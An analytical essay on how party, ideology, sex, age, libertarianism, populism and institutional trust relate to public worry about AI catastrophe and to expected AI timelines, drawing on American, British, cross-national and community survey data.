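In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin team asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI would be for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers by party, sex, age and education, but doesn't include a regression. The table shows the share of each group who gave one of the two highest ratings. The last column assumes two groups of equal size. The final row adds YouGov's concern question for comparison.

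| Trait | Groups compared | Shares | Gap | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats and Republicans | 48.7% and 47.0% | 1.7 | under 0.1% |
| Education | High school or less and four-year degree | 48.3% and 48.1% | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
| Sex | Women and men | 51.0% and 45.1% | 5.9 | 0.3% |
| Age | 18 to 25 and 65 or over | 57.4% and 44.1% | 13.3 | 1.8% |
| Ideology, September 2026 | Liberals and conservatives | 61% and 44% | 17 | 2.9% |

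Party made far less difference than age or sex to answers on the Wisconsin question. The wording may be part of the reason, since "risky for society" covers deepfakes and unemployment as well as extinction, and people of either party can find something in it to fear. As in the Annenberg surveys, the parties differed more over policy. Among Democrats, 54% supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. Men and women differed more on that question, at 54% and 40%.

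Women are more worried than men in almost every study that reports the comparison, but that may not mean they think catastrophe is more likely. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, women were more in favour of pausing AI research, and men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose a pause. But women were also more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, which many accounts of how it might end humanity assume. So women may worry more about a given risk, or want more caution, without thinking it more likely.

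The direction of the age effect has depended on the question. In 2023, young adults were more worried than older adults about extinction but less worried about AI in daily life.

Religion has a small effect on concern. In Palm and colleagues' model, moving from "not at all religious" to "very religious", six points on the scale, raises concern by about 0.48, nearly twice the difference between the sexes. Religiosity has almost no relation to the other three outcomes.

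People who use AI tools differ most from other groups and are much more supportive of developing the technology. Using a chatbot may reduce people's fears, or people without such fears may be more likely to start using one. If politics influences who uses AI, controlling for use also removes part of the political effect.

Sex and age could account for only a little of the 17-point ideology gap. If women made up 58% of liberals and 45% of conservatives, the six-point difference between the sexes in the Wisconsin survey would produce less than one point of the gap. If the share of people under 26 were also 15 points higher among liberals than among conservatives, and the share over 65 were 15 points lower, the survey's 13-point age difference would add two points. Holding sex and age fixed would then leave about 14 of the 17 points. Holding religion fixed might widen the gap again, because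 conservatives are more religious.

Liberals were already younger, more female and less religious than conservatives in 2023, when the gap on YouGov's question was three points the other way. Those stable differences can't explain a 20-point swing. Changes in how a trait relates to worry could explain some of it. Worry did rise among the young and fall among the middle-aged, but not by enough to account for more than a few points. A regression on the September 2026 data would probably show a political effect that the earlier regressions did not, but it would still leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

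### Britain

In 2024 the British pattern looked more like the American pattern of 2023 than the American pattern of 2026. Between 31 July and 2 August, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It then used logistic regressions, which predict a yes-or-no outcome, to relate the answers to sex, age, ethnicity, education and vote in that year's general election.

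Labour and Liberal Democrat voters tended to name climate change more often than Conservatives or supporters of Reform UK, the party furthest to the right of the four. Reform voters were the most likely to name AI, which surprised the researchers because the party's manifesto had not raised the danger. The researchers advised caution about this result. Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, so many had a space left for a less obvious answer, as some Republicans probably did in the 2023 American survey.

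Naming a cause doesn't show how probable a person thinks it is, so the survey gives no good reason to think that either the British right or the British left expected an AI catastrophe more than the other did.

British voters do divide by party on policy. In May 2026 YouGov asked about a tax on work done by AI in place of people. Between 55% and 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green supported it, compared with 38% of Conservative voters and 34% of Reform voters. This gap between left and right is about as wide as the American party gap over whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. But a tax on companies would split these voters whatever it was for, so the answers are weak evidence of what they expect from the technology.

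As in America, women in Britain are more pessimistic about AI than men. King's College London found in April 2026 that 44% of women disagreed that AI was positive for humanity and 18% agreed, while men were much more evenly split. The ONS, the national statistics office, reported in June that men were also more likely than women to expect some personal benefit from AI. Among all adults, 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, and 13% thought the reverse.

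Differences in AI use may distort comparisons between the British parties in particular. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports polling in which Labour supporters were more likely to use assistants such as ChatGPT than voters for any other major party. If users in Britain are less worried than non-users, as they are in Palm and colleagues' American data, then a raw comparison with Conservatives will make Labour voters look less worried than a comparison between people who use AI equally often would.

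Fear has also grown in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of public warnings about the technology. This rise did not necessarily follow party lines, since the American rise between 2021 and 2023 did not.

### Seven countries

The broadest test so far, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. In December 2025, respondents rated the need for AI regulation from 1 to 7. They also chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals, which varied in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

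Left-right position hardly predicted the ratings. Even at the top of its margin of error, the difference between people on the left and in the centre would be about a third as large as the coefficient for seeing AI as a high risk. People on the left and right also made similar choices between the proposals. Overall, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, and that preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable.

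Older, better educated and richer people supported regulation more, but men and women did not differ. Sex predicts worry about AI in most studies, so the lack of a difference here suggests that worry and support for regulation have partly separate causes.

The ideology result is an average across all seven countries, so it could hide opposite effects, such as the left favouring regulation in America and the right favouring it somewhere else. "Left" also means different things in Brazil, Germany and China. The model leaves out any effect that ideology has through perceived risk. The study is good evidence that ideology has no large, uniform effect on support for regulation, but much weaker evidence about any single country. It did not measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

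So far, the American pattern of 2026 has no clear counterpart abroad. The relevant foreign studies are older than the September polls or measure views on policy, so they could have missed a similar split that opened since. Still, the left was no more fearful of extinction than the right in America in 2023, and probably not in Britain in 2024, so left-wing views in themselves are unlikely to lead people to expect an AI catastrophe. The more plausible cause is something that happened in American politics after 2023, such as the change of president or the way politicians and the press began to talk about AI companies. If left-wing views were the cause, Labour and Green voters should have moved away from Conservative and Reform voters since 2024 about as far as American liberals have from conservatives.

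## Libertarianism, populism and trust in institutions

A left-right scale can give the same score to people with very different politics. An American who wants low taxes, few business rules and open borders may land in the middle, next to someone with no strong views on any of these issues. Views about state power, elites and institutions could matter more for a person's estimate of AI risk than their left-right position, because these views affect who they expect to control the technology and how well they expect it to be controlled.

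Technology founders are hard to place on a left-right scale. Political scientists who surveyed American technology entrepreneurs before the current AI boom found that most agreed with Democrats on taxes, welfare and social issues but were closer to Republicans on regulating business. The researchers argued that an industry attracts people with particular values, and that these values shape their politics alongside their financial interests. Founders who oppose AI regulation may therefore have disliked regulation before they formed any view about AI. The study did not cover AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether founders think one is likely.

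### Libertarians in Britain

The British Social Attitudes survey scores people on separate libertarian-authoritarian and left-right scales. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) compared the most libertarian third of respondents with the most authoritarian third, and the most left-wing third with the most right-wing. Respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI. Each person's score is their perceived benefit minus their concern, and ranges from −3 to +3. The table shows six of the eight uses.

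| Use of AI | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Assessing welfare claims | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Large language models | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Driverless cars | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Libertarians liked police facial recognition and automated welfare decisions much less than authoritarians did, but they were more favourable to driverless cars. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for left-right position, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, but the difference over care robots did not. Authoritarians scored 0.9 higher than libertarians on facial recognition, but only about 0.2 higher on average across all eight uses. A survey that asked about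 "AI" in general could easily have missed the disagreement.

Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians worry about AI in the public sector because it could make the state more heavy-handed. This explanation fits policing and welfare better than cancer detection, which the National Health Service mostly provides in Britain but which the two groups rated equally. Libertarians may object to officials using AI to judge or police people, rather than to public services using it at all.

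Libertarians were more likely than authoritarians (77% to 67%) to say that laws prohibiting some uses of AI and guiding the rest would make them more comfortable with it, which is the reverse of what an American might expect from the word "libertarian". The left and the right were closer together, at 76% and 70%. Having basic digital skills or a higher income predicted this answer better than either political scale did. The question is an imperfect measure of support for regulation, because people who would be uncomfortable with AI under any law had no reason to choose this option, however much regulation they wanted.

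The chapter doesn't measure catastrophe estimates, and its results can't be applied to Americans who call themselves libertarian because the British scale is about authority.

### Communities that follow AI closely

Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and reducing risks from AI is one of their main causes. Their 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 70% were on the left or centre left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. Another 7% called themselves libertarian. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that about 70% of respondents considered AI risks a top or near-top priority, including 35% who considered them a top priority.

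Pedersen and Moss looked for traits that predicted these ratings, but politics was not among them. The strongest predictor was involvement in the movement, with highly engaged people rating AI risks higher. The libertarian share of respondents was smaller in 2024 than in the survey's early years, while the priority given to AI had risen steadily, so an influx of libertarians can't explain the rise.

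Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, from an earlier round, tested whether politics predicted how highly people ranked each cause. It highlighted only effects that changed the odds of a higher ranking by a factor of nearly two or more. People outside the left and centre left had 2.8 times lower odds of giving climate change a higher priority, but the report highlighted no effect of politics on AI risk.

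That is weaker evidence than it seems. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, liberals' odds of being concerned about extinction (61 to 39) were almost exactly twice conservatives' (44 to 56). An effect that large would have been right at Rethink Charity's threshold for highlighting results. Rethink Charity also reported the political comparison as one between the left and everybody else, which groups libertarians with centrists and conservatives and would miss anything peculiar to libertarians.

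Libertarians are much more common on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members were debating AI catastrophe long before most of the public had heard of it. Of the 558 people who answered its survey at the end of 2023, 32% chose liberal as the political label that fitted them best, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat and 2% conservative. Respondents also estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The median answer was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, not only AI. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply a chance of 70% or more.

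So a community with an unusually large libertarian minority also has unusually high estimates of catastrophe, but that doesn't show that its libertarians hold those estimates. Libertarians are a quarter of the sample, so all of their estimates could be in the lower half without changing any of these figures. Only a comparison of individual answers could show whether libertarians gave higher estimates than other respondents.

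The data for such a comparison may exist. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of a blog whose audience overlaps with LessWrong's, and about 5,500 of them agreed to make their answers public. The published summary doesn't compare AI risk across political groups, but anyone can download the public responses to attempt one. The download leaves out some political questions to protect respondents who might get into trouble for their answers.

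Even a full analysis of the surveys would describe only the people who chose to take part. The EA survey had fewer than 100 people on the right and the LessWrong survey had 10 conservatives, too few for a useful comparison with liberals. Many members of these communities also joined because they were already worried about AI, or became worried after joining. Libertarians who think the danger is absurd have less reason to join or stay, so the surveys miss many of them.

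### Libertarians who fear AI and libertarians who don't

Some libertarians may well doubt the danger of AI because they dislike the proposed remedy, regulation. Psychologists call this tendency solution aversion, and it is the usual reason given for expecting libertarians to doubt AI risk. But libertarian principles only concern what governments may do, not how likely AI is to kill everyone, and a libertarian who thinks that likely can find reasons within those principles to stop AI development.

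*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* starts from the old rule that your right to swing your fist ends where another person's nose begins. It argues that a company violates people's rights when it risks their lives without their consent, so restricting it is no more an exception to libertarianism than a ban on punching people. It proposes requiring AI companies to buy insurance against apocalypse, at premiums that would make reckless behaviour unaffordable.

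As a rough calculation, suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, and the insurer values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $8 trillion, so a fair premium would be more than any company could pay. A libertarian who accepts the argument could therefore want a stricter limit on AI than most supporters of regulation do.

Other libertarians oppose regulation because they think it slows innovation and economic growth, which usually makes people worse off. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone has reason to want it slowed. They can support AI regulation for the delay it would cause while still believing that regulators are clumsy.

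The opposite view is at least as easy to find. *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes new rules. It cites some technologists' view that even much more advanced AI would lack the power to threaten humanity, and argues that people can use AI to defend against its misuse, much as spam filters stop spam. Both are factual claims that, if true, would justify a lower catastrophe estimate whatever a person thinks of government.

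The newsletter From the New World is more hostile. Supporters of regulation had raised three problems: AI may develop unexpected abilities, it is hard to keep safe once in use, and it spreads easily. The newsletter calls all three "synonyms for freedom" because, it argues, they amount to innovation, easy improvement and free speech. This is an objection to what regulators might do, and it gives no reason to think the problems are unlikely to cause a disaster.

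Libertarians also hold fairly different views of the state. Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* describes its writer as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" who accepts the state as "a kind of tragic necessity", with a role in areas such as national defence. Someone with this view could see controlling a dangerous AI system as part of defence. A libertarian who rejects the state altogether would need a different solution.

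These essays show that alarmed and dismissive libertarians both exist, but not how many there are of each. Estimating this from the people who campaign for AI regulation would be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 libertarians and 20 of 100 other people are alarmed about AI. Everyone who is alarmed campaigns for regulation, as do 40 people in the second group who are not alarmed but have unrelated reasons, such as protecting jobs. No other libertarians campaign for it. All 20 libertarian campaigners are then alarmed, compared with 20 of the 60 others, even though alarm is equally common in the two groups as a whole.

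A split among libertarians would also be hard to see in an ordinary poll. If half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half at 39%, their average would match that of non-libertarians who all said 20%, even though libertarianism would predict an unusually low or high estimate. Researchers would have to compare how spread out the answers were, and ordinary polls reach too few libertarians for that. Libertarians may doubt AI risk on average, but that remains a guess without data on how spread out their answers are.

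### Populism

Populists on the left and the right believe that a self-serving elite runs society at the expense of ordinary people. A few rich companies building a technology that could replace workers are an obvious target for them.

Toscano and Stone (2026) tested this message against others in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation, with extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents read five statements by public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names.

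| Speaker | What the statement claims | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and is installing a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve lives by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
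| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Hawley's attack on the elite drew more agreement than any of the three statements in favour of AI, but less than half of respondents agreed with it, and they were more enthusiastic about the Pope's milder statement. Andreessen's statement divided people most evenly, with 31% disagreeing. The comparison is loose because each statement makes several claims. Someone who fears for their job could agree with Hawley without having any view about a powerful elite.

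Toscano and Stone don't give the party breakdown for these statements in their main text, so it is unclear from the 44% figure whether anti-elite feeling about AI crosses party lines. Their evidence for agreement across the parties comes from views on policy. About 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and support for regulating the companies was strong among both Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters.

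The researchers also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about a candidate who was randomly assigned a party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three positions. Respondents said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans disagreed about federal preemption, a law that would stop states from regulating AI. Republican voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 opposed Republican candidates who supported it, while those in blue states favoured them. A left-right scale would place these two groups close together, although they wanted opposite things on this question.

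The Institute for Family Studies has publicly opposed preemption, so the findings call for some caution. The researchers say they worded the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI. The finding on children is probably reliable, since few people would defend a company whose product had harmed a child.

In one of the survey's scenarios, an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 69% of voters thought the company should be liable. The question described the accident as having happened, so the answers don't show how likely voters thought it was. Anti-elite feeling could raise or lower catastrophe estimates. A populist who expects companies to hide dangers has a reason to give a high estimate. But many of the loudest warnings come from scientists and company bosses, who are also an elite, so a populist could instead dismiss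 the danger as hype.

### Trust in companies, scientists and government

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 3% of adults trusted them a lot and 21% trusted them somewhat, while 29% did not trust them much and 45% did not trust them at all.

The poll's totals don't show that this distrust is connected to concern about human survival. With 74% of adults distrustful and 73% concerned, at least 47% must be both, whether or not distrustful people are more worried than others. Trust in company leaders is also too rare to distinguish Americans very well. Comparing people who have little trust with people who have none might be more informative.

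People also want rules for reasons other than distrust. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and that 24% had at least some trust in the companies' leaders. At least 10% of adults must therefore have held both views.

Palm and colleagues tested trust in science as a predictor in their May 2024 survey, in which neither party's supporters differed significantly from other respondents. Each extra point of trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 0.17 points less concern about AI. That amounts to about one point across the whole scale, nearly four times the difference between men and women. People with greater trust also supported developing AI more and believed more strongly that its benefits outweigh its risks.

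This effect is easy to overstate because few people are at the ends of the scale. The coefficient and its standard error imply that trust in science explained about 3% of the differences in concern that remained after accounting for the other traits. Ideology explained about as much in YouGov's September 2026 poll.

The measure also doesn't fit its name well. Palm and colleagues asked whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or creates unintended consequences and new problems. Someone could fully trust scientists to be honest and still think their discoveries cause problems. The question comes close to asking about AI, since AI is a product of science that may create new problems. It probably measures optimism about technology, and it would be surprising if that did not predict views on AI.

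Palm and colleagues mention earlier research in which conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did. If low trust raises worry, conservatives should worry more about AI than liberals do. This prediction fits Pew's results up to 2023, when Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life, but not its 2026 results. The concerns in Palm and colleagues' survey did not include extinction, so trust could affect catastrophe estimates differently.

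Similarly, Pedersen and Moss found that effective altruists who gave AI risks a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that their community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. This attitude may date from a time when few mainstream experts took AI catastrophe seriously. It could now lead a person to reject warnings from well-known scientists.

The party gap in trust in government, by contrast, reverses when the presidency changes parties, as Gallup found for institutions in general and Pew for the regulation of AI. Distrust of the government is therefore associated with being a Democrat in 2026, but was associated with being a Republican a few years earlier.

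If people who distrust the government are more worried about AI, a change of president would shift worry from one party to the other. Polls moved in that direction after 2023, but the effect is probably too small to explain the whole change. In early 2026, Republicans were 21 points more likely than Democrats to trust the government to use technology responsibly. If people who distrust it were 20 points more likely to worry about extinction, the trust gap would make Democrats about 4 points more worried than Republicans.

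If the trust gap had been just as wide in the other direction in 2023, the change of president would have moved the worry gap by about 8 points. YouGov recorded a 20-point swing between liberals and conservatives. Trust in government could explain all of it only if distrustful people were about 48 points more likely to worry than trusting ones. Trust could plausibly explain some of the shift, but something else must explain the rest.

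### Trust as part of an estimate

Different levels of trust in institutions can also justify different estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds very powerful AI, that the AI fails in a dangerous way, and that institutions fail to contain it. Anna and Ben both put the chance of the first at 50%, and the chance of the second, if the first happens, at 30%. They therefore agree that the chance of a dangerous failure is 15%.

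Anna and Ben agree about the technology but disagree about institutions. Anna thinks regulators and companies would probably notice the problem and shut the system down, so she puts the chance that they don't at 0.2. Ben has read about regulators who missed the warning signs before other disasters, and he puts it at 0.6. Anna's overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9%.

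If Ben's distrust is common in his party, its members will give higher estimates in a poll. To find out who is closer to the truth, Anna and Ben should discuss how well institutions have coped with other dangerous technologies. Debating how AI works would not help them.

In this example, distrust alone can raise an estimate to 15% at most, even for someone certain that institutions will fail. The typical attendee at the Harvard lecture gave an estimate far above 15%, so they must have disagreed with Anna about whether powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be.

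Low trust in government doesn't determine the third number either. One sceptic may give 0.6 because they expect officials to do nothing. Another may give 0.2 because they expect officials to panic and ban the technology, which would be bad policy but might prevent the catastrophe.

Distrust can also affect more than one step. Suppose Carol shares Ben's low opinion of institutions but also distrusts the scientists who warn about AI, and so puts the chance of a dangerous failure at 0.1. Her estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 3%, the same as Anna's. A study comparing general trust with catastrophe estimates could find no correlation among people like these, even though trust influenced every answer. Surveys would need to ask separately about trust in the people who warn about AI and trust in the people who would have to act on the warnings.

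Ben's reasoning is harder to defend for long-term questions because it depends on who is president. Suppose he puts the chance of institutional failure at 0.2 when his own party is in power and 0.6 when the other party is. For a question about the next two years, it makes sense for him to answer 3% under one president and 9% under the other. Over the next fifty years, he should expect both parties to govern for part of the time. If he expects them to govern for equal amounts of time, and the danger is spread evenly over the period, he should use 0.4 and answer 6% whoever is president. A voter from the other party with the reverse probabilities should also answer 6%.

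## Political differences in expected AI timelines

An AI timeline is a person's expectation of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most jobs as well as people can. Anna and Ben agreed about how likely powerful AI was but disagreed about institutions. Democrats and Republicans might instead disagree about the technology, including how soon powerful AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to fear it soon, even if they have a low opinion of regulators.

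Questions about AI timelines are less obviously political than questions about harm. Lost jobs and a surveillance state are old subjects of party argument, while whether AI will translate better than a professional translator mostly isn't. Comparing answers to the two kinds of question should therefore help show whether partisans disagree about AI's progress, its harms, or both.

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. If this is because the parties hold different beliefs about the technology, Democrats should think AI is more capable or expect it to improve faster. If it is because they hold different beliefs about institutions, the parties should agree about what AI can do but disagree about who will control it, how they will use it and what harm will follow.

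Values could bias Republicans' estimates of AI capability in either direction. If Republicans like AI more, they may rate it well on everything, calling it both more capable and less harmful. If they play down AI because they dislike regulation, they would have a motive to call it less capable as well as less harmful.

There is little evidence for choosing between these. Most of it comes from one YouGov survey in spring 2026, which asked about AI's abilities now and in ten years, not about dates. Its tables break down the results by party and 2024 vote but not by ideology.

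### What each party thinks AI can do

YouGov (2026) asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks, and how it will compare in a decade. Each respondent rated a random 15 of the tasks. The table shows the share who called AI "much better" or "somewhat better" than professionals.

| Task | Democrats, now | Republicans, now | Democrats, in ten years | Republicans, in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
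| Translating languages | 40% | 58% | 43% | 52% |
| Creating software | 31% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 22% | 29% | 30% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 21% | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| Creating visual art | 18% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Writing news articles | 13% | 27% | 22% | 29% |
| Driving cars | 13% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Running a business | 16% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Average of all 22 tasks | 17% | 24% | 22% | 26% |

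Republicans rated today's AI higher than Democrats did on every task except running a business, by an average of 7 points. For AI ten years from now, the average gap was 4 points. Republicans gave higher ratings on 16 tasks, Democrats did on four, and the two parties tied on two. Independents were close to Democrats, at 17% for today's AI and 22% for ten years from now. The gap between Trump and Harris voters was similar to the party gap, at 8 points for today's AI and between 4 and 5 points for ten years from now.

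About 250 Democrats and 210 Republicans rated each task, so the margin of error on a single gap is roughly eight to twelve points. The present gaps on translation, visual art and news writing are well outside that margin, but most of the others are not. The 21 gaps in the same direction aren't independent evidence, because the same people rated many tasks. If a person's answers on different tasks correlate at about 0.4, which is a guess, the margin of error on the average gap is about five points. The average present gap is then probably real, but the average ten-year gap could be chance.

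The answers about the future are also odd, because 47% of all respondents thought AI was already better than professional translators, but only 45% thought it would be in ten years. Few people can have expected AI to get worse at translation, so some were probably giving their general impression of AI in both answers. Still, the average rose between the questions about today and those about ten years from now, by about 6 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. Democrats rated today's AI lower but expected it to improve more.

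Software and scientific research matter most for arguments about catastrophe, since an AI that is good at both could speed up its own development. When asked about AI today, Republicans were 7 points ahead of Democrats on each. When asked about AI in ten years, the parties were nearly level, at 38% and 37% for software and 30% and 28% for research.

### Capability against harm

The same survey measured people's concern about 15 possible results of AI, and here Democrats were more concerned. The table shows seven of those results.

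| Possible result of AI | Democrats, very concerned | Republicans, very concerned | Democrats, at least somewhat | Republicans, at least somewhat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 54% | 34% | 72% | 68% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 59% | 42% | 81% | 79% |
| Spread of political propaganda | 63% | 46% | 78% | 71% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 59% | 43% | 80% | 70% |
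| Less human oversight of decisions | 63% | 48% | 82% | 78% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 49% | 39% | 75% | 69% |
| More human dependency on technology | 48% | 48% | 80% | 79% |
| Average of all 15 results | 54% | 45% | 78% | 75% |

Democrats are more concerned than Republicans about harms from AI. The gap averages almost 10 points for people who are very concerned and 3 points for people who are at least somewhat concerned, so Republicans share most of these worries but hold them less strongly. The gap in views of AI's capability depends much less on the threshold. Among Republicans, 43% think AI is at least equal to professionals now and 45% think it will be in ten years, compared with 35% and 41% of Democrats. Republicans therefore rate AI as more capable but worry less about harm, and the two gaps are roughly similar in size.

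Democrats think today's AI is less powerful than Republicans do, so beliefs about its current power can't explain why Democrats are more worried. Democrats also expect AI to improve faster, which could add a little to their worry, but they only end up expecting future AI to be about as powerful as Republicans do. The largest gaps between the parties are over companies' power, jobs, propaganda and surveillance, which concern how AI is controlled and used, and its consequences.

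Two other questions in the survey show the same pattern. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to expect AI to raise workers' productivity (31% and 30%), but 72% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Expectations about productivity did vary by education, with 48% of people with a college degree expecting an increase, compared with 23% of people without one.

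The answers on productivity and trust are also evidence that Republicans' general liking for AI doesn't explain the whole capability gap. Half of Republicans and 47% of Democrats trusted AI at least a fair amount to give accurate information, and 27% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats trusted it to make ethical decisions. People who liked AI in general would presumably trust it more than that. Liking may still explain part of the gap, which was widest for translation, art and news writing, tasks whose results people can see and enjoy or resent.

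In the spring, there was little party difference over extinction to explain. The wide gap between liberals and conservatives appeared only in September. Liberals may have shortened their timelines over the summer, as well as becoming more worried, but the spring figures can't show whether they did.

### AI use and news

Two later polls also found Republicans more impressed by AI. In one, an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026), 42% of Republicans said that AI's thinking and reasoning were already as good as humans' or better, and 43% said they were worse. Democrats and independents leaned towards "worse". Age made more difference than party. Among adults under 45, 48% chose "as good" or "better", compared with 31% of older adults.

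The other poll, from July, shows how easily partisanship can affect answers to a question about AI's capabilities. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports how people compared AI's thinking with their own and that of 13 public figures. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above most of the figures, except for Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk. Each party was also much more likely to say that AI out-thinks members of the other party than members of its own. These answers reflect opinions of politicians more than opinions of AI. Partisanship is less likely to affect the spring survey's comparison of AI with professional translators or surgeons, though the "writing news articles" item may have led some Republicans to rate journalists lower.

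Differences in AI use are a less political explanation. In the July poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to say that it reasons better than humans, and Republicans used it more than Democrats. But survey results differ on which party uses it more. In YouGov's spring survey, 41% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans used AI tools at least weekly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 18% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, while similar shares used it almost every day (22% and 25%).

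Even Annenberg's figures leave most of the capability gap unexplained. If users were 30 points more likely than non-users to rate AI above professionals, a six-point difference in non-use would make Republicans about 2 points more likely to do so. The actual average gap was 7 points.

News coverage is a worse explanation for why Democrats rate today's AI lower but expect more improvement. In the Annenberg survey, 52% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans had heard, read or seen a great deal or a lot about AI. If this coverage had convinced people that AI was capable, Democrats should have rated today's AI higher. Coverage might instead teach people about both AI's mistakes and its rapid progress, which would fit the pattern, but nobody has tested that. People who already worry about AI may also follow news about it more closely.

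### Will machines surpass people?

YouGov's spring survey asked whether AI will ever become more intelligent than people, without specifying a date. 59% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that it already was or that it was at least somewhat likely to be eventually, a gap within the margin of error. The parties differed more clearly in the share who called it "not likely at all", which was 18% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats. A minority of Republicans apparently think that machine intelligence has a limit, though they could still be impressed by what AI does now. This is the only result here that fits the idea that people play down the technology to avoid its implications, but a religious or philosophical belief about minds would explain it just as well.

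In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. It estimated that 67% of adults thought this at least moderately likely and 15% thought it not at all likely. It reported large differences by age, with older people more sceptical. It also reported party differences on other questions but not on this one, so any party gap was probably small.

Rethink Priorities also modelled predictors of everyday worry about AI. The strongest was expecting AI to do more harm than good, followed by thinking extinction likely within fifty years. Believing that AI would surpass human intelligence was a weaker predictor than either. If that still holds, supporters of two parties could agree completely about superhuman AI and still differ considerably in how much they worry.

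The longest series comes from *Robot intelligence*, a question YouGov has asked twice a year since January 2021. People choose whether most robots have already become more intelligent than humans, will be able to in the future, or never will. The answers give a crude timeline, but "most robots" is an odd thing to ask about, because someone who thinks a chatbot is more intelligent than they are may not think the same of a robot vacuum cleaner.

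Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) republishes 11 rounds of the answers by age and sex but not by party. Each round surveyed 1,001 to 1,085 adults. If a third of them belonged to each party, the margin of error on the gap between parties in one round would be about ten points, too wide to detect a gap like the one in the spring survey. Pooling all 11 rounds would reduce the margin to about three points. That would show whether the parties had differed on average since 2021, but not whether they had drifted apart since 2023, which is the more interesting question.

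### Surveys that ask for dates

Polls that ask for an actual date or a dated probability are rarer. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports an early one from 2018, which asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Among people with a computing or engineering degree, the median for 2028 was only slightly lower, at 50%. The researchers compared Republicans and Democrats on support for developing such machines, not on these forecasts, and found no significant difference.

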